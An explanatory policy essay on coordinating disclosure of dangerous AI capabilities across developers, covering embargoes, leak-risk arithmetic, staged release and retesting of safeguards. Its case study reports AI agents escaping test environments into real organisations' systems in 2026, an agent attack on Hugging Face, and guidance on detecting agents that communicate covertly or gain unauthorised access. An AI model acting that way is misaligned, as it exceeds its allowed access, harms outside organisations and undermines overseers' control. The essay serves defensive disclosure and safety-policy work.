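To judge a company's security, the finder can ask which level it claims on the five-level scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The levels range from resisting amateurs to resisting the top-priority operations of the most capable states. An outside audit makes the claim much more credible. But the scale concerns the theft of models, and a company may protect its models better than its email.

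The finder can check whether each developer has a staffed contact by sending them all the same short message, which names a general field such as biology and asks for a responsible person and a secure channel. CERT/CC quotes Stock, Pellegrino and Rossow, who studied large-scale notifications to website operators in 2016 and concluded that finding the right contact remained the main challenge. DeepSeek would do well on having a staffed contact, since it answered CERT/CC's jailbreak report within three weeks, but less well on past conduct, because it played the problem down.

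Leading American companies have blemishes too. OpenAI's record should include its agent's attack on Hugging Face in 2026.

Membership of an industry body is weak evidence that a company follows good practice. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), a group of companies that make DNA to order, develops good practice for screening those orders. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza genome. Of 38 companies, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. FMF members have at least signed limits on how they may use what they learn, but signing doesn't show that they keep to them.

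If Chinese law may require a developer to report a notice to a ministry, the finder should treat the ministry as another reader and ask whether they would tell it directly. Such a legal duty doesn't mean the developer is careless, and the finder should ask the same question about an American developer that regularly briefs intelligence officials.

These signs let the finder sort developers into those that are strong on most of them, those with a mixed record, and those that are weak or unknown, though they won't give an exact probability of a leak. A new company with no record belongs in the last group until it has answered a few messages.

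### Sorting the content by risk

For each part of the notice, the finder should ask what a malicious reader could do with it that they couldn't already do with public material. Tessa Alexanian, of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), says on a Microsoft Research podcast that this comparison let her team publish more, because some alarming-sounding details added little to what was already public.

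For the pathogen notice, a request to test for a general type of task is the safest thing to share. Advice about safeguards is riskier, and the statement that several models have the capability is riskier still. The test and the elicitation method are much riskier, since either could help a developer train for the skill. Transcripts in which a model gives dangerous instructions are the riskiest. No developer needs another company's transcripts to fix its own model, so the finder should keep them out of every notice and show them only to the team that checks the result.

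The finder should also say how far each recipient may pass the information on. FIRST maintains a set of labels for this, the Traffic Light Protocol. Its "red" label restricts information to the individuals who receive it, and "amber+strict" restricts it to their organisation. The labels depend on recipients' good faith, but recipients cannot later claim that nobody told them the message was confidential.

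### Ways to warn a developer without sending everything

The least revealing option is to send safeguard advice without the evidence. The finder recommends that the developer block or monitor a category of laboratory requests, and supplies harmless questions that the new filter should still let through. The category should be wider than the finding, so that a reader can't work out which step prompted the advice. However, the developer has to trust the advice without seeing the evidence, and a product team may not want to annoy biologists on the advice of someone it doesn't know. An endorsement from the UK AISI would give the developer more reason to act.

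The finder, or a government institute, can also run the test without giving it to the developer. The developer provides access to its model, ideally without safeguards, and learns only whether the model met the threshold and in how many runs. This is more convincing than advice because the result concerns the developer's own model. But a closed model normally runs on the developer's servers, which receive every question. The developer would have to agree not to record the questions, or let a third party run the model on the third party's machines. With a released open-weight model, the finder can run everything itself.

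In a supervised briefing, the finder shows two or three named specialists from the developer how it elicited the capability. They can ask questions but take no copies. This works well for sharing the elicitation method because it leaves no document to forward. The specialists will still remember the gist, so the finder should ask for people who work on safeguards and not on training.

A late notice contains everything but arrives shortly before publication. Vanhoef chose this approach for future notices to OpenBSD. It gives the recipient less time to leak or copy the finding, but also less time to prepare. Two weeks might be enough to extend an existing filter, but probably not to build and test a new one.

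Finally, the finder can send everyone the same notice at once. This makes sense when the content is nearly public, when the developers seem about equally careful, or when the secret has started to leak. It also avoids a problem that arises when notices differ, because employees of different developers talk to one another, and a developer that hears of a rival's fuller notice will know there is more to find out.

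The table matches these options to the three groups of developers.

| Content | Strong on most signs | Mixed record | Weak or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to test for a general type of task | Send | Send | Send |
| Safeguard advice | Send | Send | Send, in wide categories |
| The test | Send, with written limits on use | Run it for them | Run it for them, if they agree |
| Elicitation method | Send to named people | Supervised briefing or late notice | Withhold |
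| Names of other affected developers | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |

The names appear in nobody's notice because a developer can repair its own safeguards without knowing which rivals have the same problem.

### A worked example

Even with the table, the finder still has to decide whether a particular notice would do more good than harm. Suppose again that six careful developers have the full notice, each with a 2% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11%. If the finder also gave the full notice to two less careful developers, each with a 15% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would rise to 1 − (0.98^6 × 0.85^2), or about 36%. As before, the numbers are invented and the leaks are assumed to be independent.

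Suppose also that a leak of the full notice would do 100 units of harm. A leak by the seventh developer makes a difference only if none of the first six has leaked, which has a probability of 89%. The expected harm from telling the seventh is therefore 0.89 × 0.15 × 100, or about 13 units. If the notice would prevent only 6 units of harm by leading that developer to improve its safeguards, the finder shouldn't send it.

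Safeguard advice without the evidence would do less harm if it leaked, say 20 units. The expected harm from sending it falls to 0.89 × 0.15 × 20, or about 2.7 units. If the developer would follow most of the advice without knowing the reason for it, and so prevent 5 units of harm, the finder should send the advice.

The net benefit of a late notice falls in between. If the 15% chance of a leak is spread evenly over a 90-day embargo, telling the developer 14 days before the end cuts the chance of a leak to about 2.5%, and the expected harm from a leak to about 2 units. The developer would have less time to act, so suppose the notice prevents only 3 units of harm, for a net benefit of about 1 unit.

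| What the seventh developer gets | Harm if it leaks | Chance that this developer leaks it | Expected cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full notice now | 100 | 15% | 13.3 | 6 | −7.3 |
| Safeguard advice now | 20 | 15% | 2.7 | 5 | +2.3 |
| Full notice 14 days before publication | 100 | 2.5% | 2.2 | 3 | +0.8 |

The general rule is to give a developer a version of the notice only if

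B > S × p × L

where B is the harm that the developer would prevent after receiving that version, p is the chance that it leaks it, and L is the harm such a leak would do. S is the chance that nobody who already has the finding leaks it. To calculate S, the finder multiplies together (1 − p) for each of those recipients. If several versions pass, the best one has the largest value of B − (S × p × L).

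### What changes the answer

A finder can't know that a developer's chance of leaking is 15%, but it may not need to. In the example, the full notice becomes worth sending when *p* falls below about 7%, so the finder only has to judge whether the developer's *p* is above or below that. If it can't tell, it can choose a safer version.

A supervised briefing can also lower *p* by limiting the number of readers. If each reader has a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak from a developer is 2% with four readers and 15% with 32. At that rate, the seventh developer would drop below the 7% line if no more than about a dozen of its employees read the notice. A less careful company can therefore be told more in a supervised briefing, provided that the attendees don't circulate their own summary afterwards.

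The finding may also become public without a leak. CERT/CC says that documented cases of two people independently discovering the same software vulnerability are relatively rare. The best-known case is probably Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL. AI developers train similar models in similar ways, so independent discovery may be more common among them. If there is a 70% chance that someone else will reveal the finding during the embargo, the expected harm from sending the seventh developer a full notice falls from 13 units to about 4, and the finder should send it. That result fits the simulated network attack, which AISI had already described publicly.

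The rule can allow too many recipients, because each careless one lowers S and so makes telling the next look less harmful. Telling the seventh developer adds about 13 units of expected harm, but telling an identical eighth adds only 11. Once six careless developers had the full notice, the rule would allow another, although the secret would have only about a one-in-three chance of lasting. The finder should therefore also work out the expected harm from telling everyone on the list. In the example, telling both careless developers adds about 25 units and prevents 12.

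How much harm a developer can prevent depends on what the others have done. Once six of the seven developers block a type of pathogen request, people who want that help will move to the seventh. Telling that developer might then prevent 20 units of harm instead of 6, which would justify even the full notice. An open-weight developer can also prevent more harm if it has not yet released its model.

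The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that a developer keeps the secret but trains its models towards the capability. The finder can include this risk by adding the chance of such misuse multiplied by its harm. With a 10% chance and 30 units of harm, the expected harm from sending the seventh developer the full notice rises from 13 units to 16. Safeguard advice would still be worth sending if this risk added less than 2.3 units. It probably would, because advice about what to block contains little that helps with training.

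### Whether the developers will act

A developer that neither leaks nor misuses a notice may still do nothing with it. *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2007) presents an economic model of the equivalent problem in software. In the model, a coordinator tries to minimize the total loss to society, while each vendor looks after its own interests. The coordinator sets the length of the embargo, called the grace period, and the vendor decides whether to produce a patch.

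With a single vendor, the best policy always results in a patch. The economists found that a vendor may produce a patch even if the coordinator sets no deadline, so the threat of publication is not the reason.

When several vendors share the flaw, even the best policy can't guarantee that all of them will patch it. If they all do, the shared grace period falls between the periods the coordinator would have chosen for each vendor separately. For example, if it would have given one vendor 30 days and another 90, a shared period of 60 days would make the first vendor's users wait longer than necessary and rush the second vendor.

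This is a reason to vary what developers receive and when, although the model gives all the vendors one grace period, so it can't be used to estimate how much staggering would help. It also suggests the finder should discount B for the chance that a developer won't act. If a developer could prevent 12 units of harm but has only a 50% chance of acting, B is 6. An AI developer may have less reason to act than a software vendor, because its own customers mostly don't suffer the harm. The finder can improve the odds by asking for something small and definite, such as a reply within ten days saying whether the developer has run the test.

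The economists also found that early-warning systems, which give selected users information about a flaw before a patch exists, don't necessarily reduce the total loss. Briefing banks or hospitals early may therefore not always help. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview had a stronger justification than an ordinary early warning, because it gave defenders a tool for finding flaws as well as warning them of the danger.

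### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project is a well-documented case in which researchers staged the release of a dangerous biological finding. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used open-source AI tools to redesign the potent toxin ricin, changing the protein's sequence while trying to keep its shape, which largely determines what a protein does. Companies that make DNA to order mostly screen for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so they can miss a redesigned toxin.

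The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the researchers sent their sequences to four DNA companies and that virtually all the sequences passed the screening. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* lists Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) as two companies that helped with the first tests. Competing companies' defences had the same weakness, and Microsoft told people about it in stages.

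| When | Who learned of it | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Leaders of Twist and IDT | Redesigned sequences to run through their own screening |
| Autumn 2023 | A few trusted contacts, including US officials | A paper describing the result |
| Until mid-2024 | A working group that included makers of screening software and biosecurity specialists | The means to build and test fixes |
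| About July 2024 | IGSC members worldwide | The weakness, the fix and where to get updated software |
| December 2024 | The public | A preprint with sensitive details removed |
| October 2025 | The public | A paper in Science, with sensitive data available on application |

According to The Tech, the National Security Council's biosecurity lead at the time advised Horvitz's team in October 2023 not to distribute the first paper. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, asked whom the team could safely tell. The team reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. This applies Alexanian's question to people, since such a reader gains little from the notice. But the test considers only expertise, so a careless expert would pass.

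The team then widened the test from ricin to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. It generated more than 70,000 variants on computers and manufactured none of them. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one screening tool had flagged only about 23% of the variants, and that average detection reached 72% after most vendors upgraded their software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report an average of 97% in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, but only for the variants they judged more likely to still work as toxins or viral proteins. A later review, *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, repeats the 97% without that qualification.

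The higher figure is more relevant to safety, because a redesigned toxin that no longer works isn't dangerous. But it depends on computer predictions of which variants would work. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*) tested four of the repaired tools on short fragments of the redesigned sequences. Two performed adequately without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many fragments and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. The researchers warn that today's screening would fail if AI tools could design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

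On the Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says that the first fix took a week or two, while deciding what to publish took one and a half to nearly two years. Some experts urged full openness, while others warned against giving criminals instructions. Science's reviewers later asked for some of the details the team had withheld from its paper.

The solution was to divide the sensitive material into three tiers. The least sensitive tier held only the redesigned sequences. The second added a record of which sequences the screening tools had caught, which would help someone choose one that evaded them. The third held the software for producing new variants. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that researchers apply to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and purpose, and that a committee of experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign agreements with non-disclosure terms.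 IBBIS can release material once the risk subsides, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

Someone who finds a dangerous capability in AI models could divide the evidence in the same way, into the test questions, the record of which models answered them, and the elicitation software. But the Paraphrase Project was an easier case than a dangerous capability found in several developers' models. No DNA company wanted to sell ricin, so a recipient had little to gain from misusing the notice. The companies also already belonged to a consortium. Most importantly, the team had a fix before it told the whole industry, so a leak from one of the many new recipients would have done much less harm than a leak in 2023.

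A finder dealing with AI developers can copy that sequence to some extent, by telling the most careful developers first and waiting until they have strengthened their safeguards. If this cut the harm of a leak from 100 units to 40 in the worked example, the full notice to the seventh developer would add about 5 units of expected harm and prevent 6, so it would become worth sending. The harm of a leak would fall less if the seventh developer's own model were already on sale without safeguards, because a leak would lead people to that model.

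### Whether ranking developers is fair

One objection to this procedure is that the users of the last developer told stay exposed longest. With a dangerous AI capability, leaving one developer uninformed endangers the whole public, because a pathogen made with its model's help, for example, would spread beyond its customers. The developer suffers too, since its rivals can announce on publication day that they have already dealt with the problem.

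The other objection is that whoever ranks companies by carefulness may favour friends. In an Aspen Digital essay on who gets early access to AI models with strong cyber abilities, four employees of the telecommunications company Comcast argue that when developers choose privately, the organisations left out have to guess whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships". Comcast is the kind of company that would want such access, but the point applies equally to notices. A tester that relies on a few large developers for early models will know their staff and may trust them for that reason. The four signs of care also favour companies that can afford auditors and a full-time security contact.

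Sending every developer the same notice would still be unfair. If the finder included only what the least careful developer could safely be told, the careful ones might not learn enough to test their models properly, and the public would be less safe. If the finder included everything, it would be accepting a much greater risk of a leak on everyone's behalf.

A better reply to the first objection is that the last developer to get the evidence can still get help early. In the worked example, safeguard advice prevented 5 of the 6 units of harm that the full notice would have prevented. The gap in protection is therefore small if the developer acts on advice it can't verify. If it refuses, a test of its own model may persuade it.

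Favouritism is harder to address, but published rules would limit it. The Aspen Digital essay lists questions that rules on access to models should settle, and the same questions suit rules on notices well. Those rules would state who qualifies for early notice, what recipients must do in return, how the finder will stage the notices, who convenes the parties, and who enforces the rules. The finder or convener should write the rules before it has a finding, when it doesn't yet know which companies they will help.

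Developers also need a way to challenge their ranking. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. A finder couldn't do this during an embargo, because explaining a low ranking would reveal that it was withholding something. It could instead rate the main developers every year and show each one its own rating. A small company could then correct a mistake, or appoint the contact person it lacked, before its rating affected a disclosure.

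Somebody without contracts or friends at the developers should do the rating, which rules out many of the people who know the developers best. A retired security official or a CERT/CC coordinator might be suitable. After publication, the finder should release a record of which developers were told what, when and why, unless that would reveal something still dangerous. Outsiders could then see whether the same companies were always told first.

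These measures would not help a careful Chinese developer that was required by law to report to its government. Even if it improved its security and answered every message, the finder would still withhold the elicitation method. The finder can defend that decision only if it also withholds the method from an American developer that would pass it to the NSA.

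## Keeping the developers on one schedule and ending the secrecy

After the finder has chosen what to tell each developer, the developers have to agree how long to keep the finding secret and what to finish before it becomes public. CERT/CC has a detailed procedure for this called Vultron, which Householder proposed in a Software Engineering Institute report (2022). The version in the report is numbered 0.4.0, and Householder did not promise that later versions would be compatible. He meant it to be followed by hand or built into software, so its steps are exact enough to borrow.

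### Vultron's three tracks

Vultron divides a case into three tracks that run in parallel, according to CERT/CC's *Vultron Process Models*. Each track is a finite automaton, a fixed list of states and the permitted moves between them.

Each participant has its own report track, which records what it has done with the report. A vendor receives the report and judges it valid or invalid. It either accepts a valid report and starts work, or defers it. The vendor can take up a deferred report later, and can change its mind about one it judged invalid.

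The whole case shares one embargo track. Its status can be none, proposed, active, under revision or over. A case can't have two active embargoes at once.

The case-state track records the answers to six yes-or-no questions. The first three are whether each vendor knows about the problem, has a fix ready, and has put the fix in place. A vendor reaches these steps in order, so it is in one of four positions. The other three are whether the public knows about the problem, whether an exploit is public, and whether anyone has observed attacks. These can combine in eight ways, so each vendor has 4 × 8 = 32 possible states.

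Suppose four developers receive a notice that their models can help with a dangerous step in pathogen work. One may still be checking the claim while another already has a new filter running, but the same embargo covers both. A newspaper story about the finding would affect all four developers without making any of their models safer.

Householder ranks the orders in which the six events could happen, and in the best one the fix is in place before the public knows. He calls this "a rare engineering feat" for software, because users usually have to know about a fix to install it. But the developer of a closed AI model can add a filter on its own servers, so all the closed models on the list could be protected before anyone publishes. The developer of an open-weight model can do this only before release.

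### How an embargo begins, changes and ends

An embargo under Vultron is an informal agreement with no penalties, and any participant may leave it. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* explains that most cases move too fast to negotiate a contract each time. But the agreement must have an exact end date and time, normally a few days to a few months away, and participants may not keep extending it to postpone publication indefinitely.

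1. A participant proposes an end date. It can do this before handing over the report, and it is usually wise to, because sending the report while a proposal is pending counts as accepting the proposed terms.
2. The other participants accept or reject the proposal. CERT/CC's *Negotiating Embargoes* allows the sender to treat silence as a rejection, and once a proposal has failed, anyone may publish. Otherwise, a company could ignore the proposal and still expect the others to stay quiet.
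3. The embargo begins when they accept. A vendor that wants to check the report first can agree to a short embargo and ask for a longer one afterwards.
4. Anyone can propose a different date. The old date stays in force until the participants accept the new one, so there is never a gap.
5. The embargo ends on the date, or earlier if something goes wrong. Its end allows the participants to publish but doesn't oblige them to.

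CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* represents each possible history of an embargo as a string of letters. The shortest successful one is *pat*, for propose, accept and terminate, and *papat* includes one accepted revision. The strings can be any length, but CERT/CC expects people to tire quickly of negotiating.

If the participants want different dates, they accept the earliest one first. For example, if a finder proposes 60 days, one developer wants 30 and another wants 90, they begin with 30 days, then consider extending to 60, and then to 90. If they all accept 60 but somebody rejects 90, the embargo lasts 60 days. CERT/CC's *Default Embargoes* justifies this by treating an embargo as a series of one-day agreements. All three want secrecy for the first 30 days and disagree only about the rest, so it would make no sense for them to end up with no embargo.

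The rule favours the most impatient participant. If the capability involved pathogens, a developer that refused an embargo longer than 30 days would be free to publish everything it had on day 31. The finder should therefore settle the embargo's end date before sending anything hazardous, and should not give the test or the elicitation method to a developer that insists on a short embargo.

### New parties, departures, leaks and attacks

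More developers will probably join during the embargo as testers examine more models. CERT/CC's *Adding Participants to an Embargoed Case* recommends starting with a small group and asking each newcomer to accept the existing date before it sees the report. The newcomer can then propose a different date. This is much easier than renegotiating with each newcomer, and it is hard for one company to refuse a date that several others have already accepted.

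Some newcomers have a policy of publishing sooner than the embargo allows, so the others may tell them later, as Vanhoef decided to do with OpenBSD. If a vendor always publishes within seven days and the embargo has three weeks left, the others can wait two weeks before telling it. CERT/CC also recommends telling participants known to leak later, in the extreme case only when everyone else learns of the problem. An AI developer who is told late can still get general safeguard advice early.

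If one participant leaves, the embargo continues for the others. CERT/CC asks the departing participant whether it will keep the secret, and asks the others to stop sending it information. They may also refuse to work with it in future if it has broken embargoes before. Householder's colleagues compare this to a repeated game in which players answer non-cooperation with non-cooperation. The threat is weaker for AI developers. A software vendor receives reports all the time and suffers if researchers stop sending them, but an AI developer may hear about a shared dangerous capability once a year and might prefer not to hear at all.

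CERT/CC's *Early Termination* lists the events that must, should or may end an embargo early. The embargo must end immediately if the vulnerability or an exploit for it becomes public. It should end if there is evidence of attacks, or evidence that adversaries have a working exploit. It may end if adversaries seem to know the technical details, or if enough vendors have fixes ready. The rule on attacks leaves some room for judgement. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Interactions with the RM and EM Process Models* points out that a narrow attack doesn't mean that attackers in general know about the flaw, so publishing might help other attackers more than defenders.

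An embargo can collapse quickly. In May 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim published technical details and a working exploit for Dirty Frag, a flaw in the Linux operating system that Kim had reported privately, after deciding that the information was already public. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) argues that any flaw in the Linux kernel affects too many vendors for a fully coordinated release. That argument applies less to AI, because a capability notice might go to ten developers instead of hundreds of vendors. But a finder whose embargo breaks should not follow Kim in publishing the method.

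### Setting a shared date without a patch

If there is no patch, the developers can tie the shared date to a measure that makes the capability harder to reach, such as a filter, closer monitoring of users, or a limit on who may use the model. Vultron's six events then need new definitions.

| Vultron event | Equivalent for a dangerous capability |
|---|---|
| Vendor aware | A named person has acknowledged the notice |
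| Fix ready | The developer has built a safeguard, monitoring or an access limit |
| Fix deployed | The measure works in every product that offers the model, and an outside tester has confirmed it |
| Public aware | The public knows that the models have the capability |
| Exploit public | A way to elicit the capability, or to get past the safeguards, is public |
| Attacks observed | Someone has used a model to do the dangerous task |

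The developers should set two dates, one for turning on their new safeguards and a later one for publication. A software embargo needs only the publication date. The developers should all turn on their safeguards at the same time because, as OpenBSD's early patch showed, one visible change can reveal to attentive outsiders where to look. The weeks between the two dates are for testing.

A schedule for seven developers might look like this.

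| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The finder names the general field and proposes an embargo |
| 3 | The developers accept 30 days, and the finder sends each one its version of the notice |
| 13 | Each developer says whether it has tested its models |
| 20 | The participants extend the embargo to day 90 |
| 60 | Each developer turns on its safeguards |
| 60–80 | Outside testers check them, and developers repair what fails |
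| 90 | Joint advisory |

To avoid antitrust trouble, the finder should set day 60 and tell each developer separately, and the developers should not discuss their launch plans with one another.

At least one developer will probably miss the date. If each of the seven has a 90% chance of being ready by day 60, independently of the others, the chance that all seven are ready is 0.9^7, or about 48%. The chance that at least six are ready is about 85%. This is why Vultron lets participants publish once a "quorum" of vendors has fixes. CERT/CC has no formula for the quorum, but suggests comparing the market share of the vendors that are ready with that of the rest, and considering the effect on critical infrastructure.

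Market share is a poor measure of the risk from an unready developer, because people who want the blocked help can switch to it however few customers it has. It would be better to extend the embargo by a few weeks for the seventh developer and have the others turn on their safeguards on day 60 anyway, since these still stop people who don't look elsewhere. Vultron recommends accepting reasonable extensions for vendors that are catching up. Until then, the finder should ask the late developer for a temporary measure, such as refusing the whole category of requests or answering them only for customers whose identity it has checked.

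### Why someone else has to retest

Under Vultron, vendors make their own announcements that a fix is ready or in place. That is reasonable when anyone can install the fix and try the old attack. But an AI developer that announces a new safeguard might be mistaken, or might have blocked only the examples in the notice. CERT/CC relied on DeepSeek's own report when it recorded the company as unaffected by one of the 2025 jailbreaks.

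Retesting is simpler than establishing the capability, which required versions of the models without safeguards. The purpose is to find out what the public can get, so an ordinary customer account is enough. The developer should agree to the retest in advance, because otherwise it may ban the account for asking dangerous questions. It should not know the date or which account will be used.

What the retester does depends on the measure.

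- For a filter, the retester sends questions that the developer has never seen, covering the same task in different words and languages. It also spends a fixed number of hours trying to get past the filter.
- For monitoring, an outsider can't tell from the model's answers whether anyone has noticed. The retester can send an agreed number of suspicious requests among ordinary ones, then ask the developer which accounts it flagged and how soon.
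- For an access limit, the retester applies as someone who shouldn't qualify, and also tries to reach the model through other companies' products.

Retesters are likely to find gaps in those other routes. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which model, version and access channel a flaw involves before they can fix it, because each model comes in many forms. Anthropic's Claude, for example, has several versions and modes, and customers can use it on its website, through a programming interface or inside other companies' products. A safeguard that works on the website may be missing elsewhere, so each route needs to be tested separately.

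As with the original finding, a run of failed attempts only puts an upper limit on the true success rate, and only for the kinds of request the retester tried. The retester should therefore report how many attempts it made and how many hours it spent instead of certifying that a model is safe. It should also repeat a small part of the test after each major update.

The UK AISI would be a good retester, and SecureBio could do the biology tests. The finder knows the task best and could also retest, but it may be attached to its own result. Whoever retests should test every developer's products, so that all the developers have to meet the same standard.

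An open-weight model that has already been released can't pass, whatever its developer does. Its entry should read "cannot be protected", and the embargo can then only give other people time to respond, such as time for DNA companies to improve their screening.

### Four companies with the same problem in 2026

In the summer of 2026, four competing developers learned that their AI agents had left test environments and entered real organisations' computer systems. The same contractor had run the tests in most cases. The developers had no shared schedule, and the public heard about the cases one at a time.

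The contractor was Irregular, a company of about 35 employees that hosts cybersecurity tests for AI developers. A fault in its test environment exposed outside systems to models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Coordinating the response to this accident should have been easier than for a capability finding, because Irregular could correct its environment without waiting for the developers to change their models.

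An earlier OpenAI incident had a different cause. On 20 July, OpenAI said that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack often appears as the first incident in the series, but *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) separates it from the tests Irregular hosted.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems during a test. Anthropic doesn't find out until August |
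| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems during testing |
| 20 July | OpenAI gives its account of the Hugging Face attack |
| Late July | Irregular privately tells the developers about the cases in its tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered three organisations' systems |
| 5 August | Meta discloses a case |
| By 7 August | OpenAI has acknowledged a case in a test run by Irregular |
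| 9 September | Anthropic adds the January case |
| By 19 September | Google confirms the May cases |

The companies learned of their problems in different ways. Hugging Face, a victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI's own announcement came later. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs, and its results came days after OpenAI's news, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* (2026). The timing suggests that the news prompted the search, though Irregular's private warning may have played a part. Anthropic said it had contacted, or tried to contact, all three organisations. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, citing CNBC, reports that Meta learned of its case from Irregular. Google does not appear to have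 explained what prompted its review or why it spoke last.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular eventually confirmed that its cases with all four companies were the same issue, and that it had told the developers in late July. Irregular had been less open in August. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that after Meta's announcement, an Irregular spokesperson told Reuters there were "no current open issues". Two days later, when Martin asked whether other clients were affected, Irregular wouldn't answer and said its investigation was continuing. If Irregular had told Google in late July, it already knew about a fourth client when it gave both replies.

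The private notification worked reasonably well, because every developer seems to have heard within days. But the developers had no agreement about what would happen next. Under Vultron, Anthropic's announcement on 30 July would have ended any embargo on the problem, since it named Irregular and described what had gone wrong. Google could still have needed time to investigate its own three cases, but its silence no longer protected a secret.

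The delay also distorted the public's understanding. Constantin argues that four companies separately losing control of their models would be alarming evidence about the models, whereas one faulty test environment is mainly evidence about a supplier. Lawmakers did not know during August and half of September how far the supplier's problem extended.

A short shared deadline, perhaps two weeks after Irregular's warning, would have been sensible. The developers could then have issued one statement giving the number of companies affected and the common cause, and each could have published its full investigation later. Separate announcements did have some advantages. If everyone had waited for Google, Anthropic's account might have come out seven weeks later, and organisations that didn't yet know about an intrusion would have had less chance to look for one. An early announcement also puts pressure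 on the other developers.

A shared schedule could also have required every company to run the same search. Anthropic's first review missed the January case. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that finding all four of Anthropic's cases took a scan of about 481 million transcripts. The January test came from the same outside partner, so about six months passed before anyone warned the developers. If Anthropic had shared its search method in early August, the other three developers could have run it before making their own announcements.

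Irregular was badly placed to set that schedule. It knew about every case, but it was responsible for the fault, and its income came from the companies it would have been coordinating. Its clients may also have required confidentiality. The companies all had legal reasons for caution. By early August, a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, and none of the companies would tell Martin whether affected organisations were considering legal action. A coordinator that had no part in the fault, such as CERT/CC, would have been better able to ask all four to publish on the same day.

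### The October guidance on test environments

The US government's most detailed response came on 16 October, in joint guidance from CISA, the NSA and CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre that is evidently CAISI under a new name. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the guidance's voluntary recommendations. The guidance says developers should build technical controls into each layer of a test environment and use outside monitoring tools to catch a model that gets access it shouldn't have. They should also search their test systems for signs that agents have left notes for one another or are communicating without permission. It recommends that developers write "shut down policies" that state when to stop a test or take a model offline, and that senior executives understand the risks before they decide to pause or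 restart a project.

The agencies warned companies not to depend on AI systems alone to watch other AI systems. But Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress the same month that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because the tests produce more data than people can read.

The guidance is about preventing another breakout, and none of the recommendations Johnson describes would put several developers on one disclosure schedule. The closest is the advice to bring in independent auditors, but an auditor that noticed a shared fault could face the same confidentiality limits as other outside testers. The incident-reporting standards that the president's task force was discussing in November could fill part of the gap if they included a deadline.

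### When to end the secrecy

The participants should agree at the start on what will end the embargo, because once something goes wrong, each company will have its own reasons for wanting more or less time. Five events should be enough, and the response to each should differ from the rule for software.

| Event | Software practice | Practice for a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer has passed a retest | End the embargo | Publish the joint advisory within a week |
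| The finding leaks | End the embargo at once | Publish a short statement within a day, and keep the method private |
| Somebody misuses the capability | Usually end the embargo | Tell governments and all the developers at once, then decide whether publishing helps |
| A developer outside the group releases a model with the capability | Consider speeding up | Contact that developer, and warn the public if the model has no effective safeguards |
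| The fixed limit arrives | Publish | Publish, but leave out names if any developer is still unprotected |

A capability finding contains several secrets, so some can stay protected after a leak, unlike in software, where the embargo covers only one. If a journalist learns that some models can help with pathogens, the elicitation method and the test are still secret. The participants can confirm the general finding and continue to withhold the rest. CERT/CC's rule that the end of an embargo creates no duty to publish is therefore even more useful here than in software. On the first day, the finder should draft a short statement confirming the general finding, since there will be no time to negotiate the wording after a leak.

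A developer that catches one customer trying to use its model for pathogen work can close the account and tell the police. Publishing the case right away could teach other customers what to try. The argument for publishing is stronger if the misuse has spread to several developers' models, or if people outside the group could protect themselves. For example, hospitals and DNA companies can act on a warning about a pathogen, and network operators can act on one about a type of cyberattack. These organizations may need a private warning before the public one.

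A company outside the coordinated group may release a model with the same capability before the embargo ends. CERT/CC advises software vendors to treat independent discovery of an embargoed flaw as a reason to move faster, and the same reasoning applies here. If the new model is open-weight, the safeguards on the other models lose much of their value the day it comes out, and continued secrecy mostly keeps defenders uninformed. Somebody should test the model before the secrecy ends, since a vague claim in a launch announcement is not enough evidence. Testing takes a few days if the model's parameters are public.

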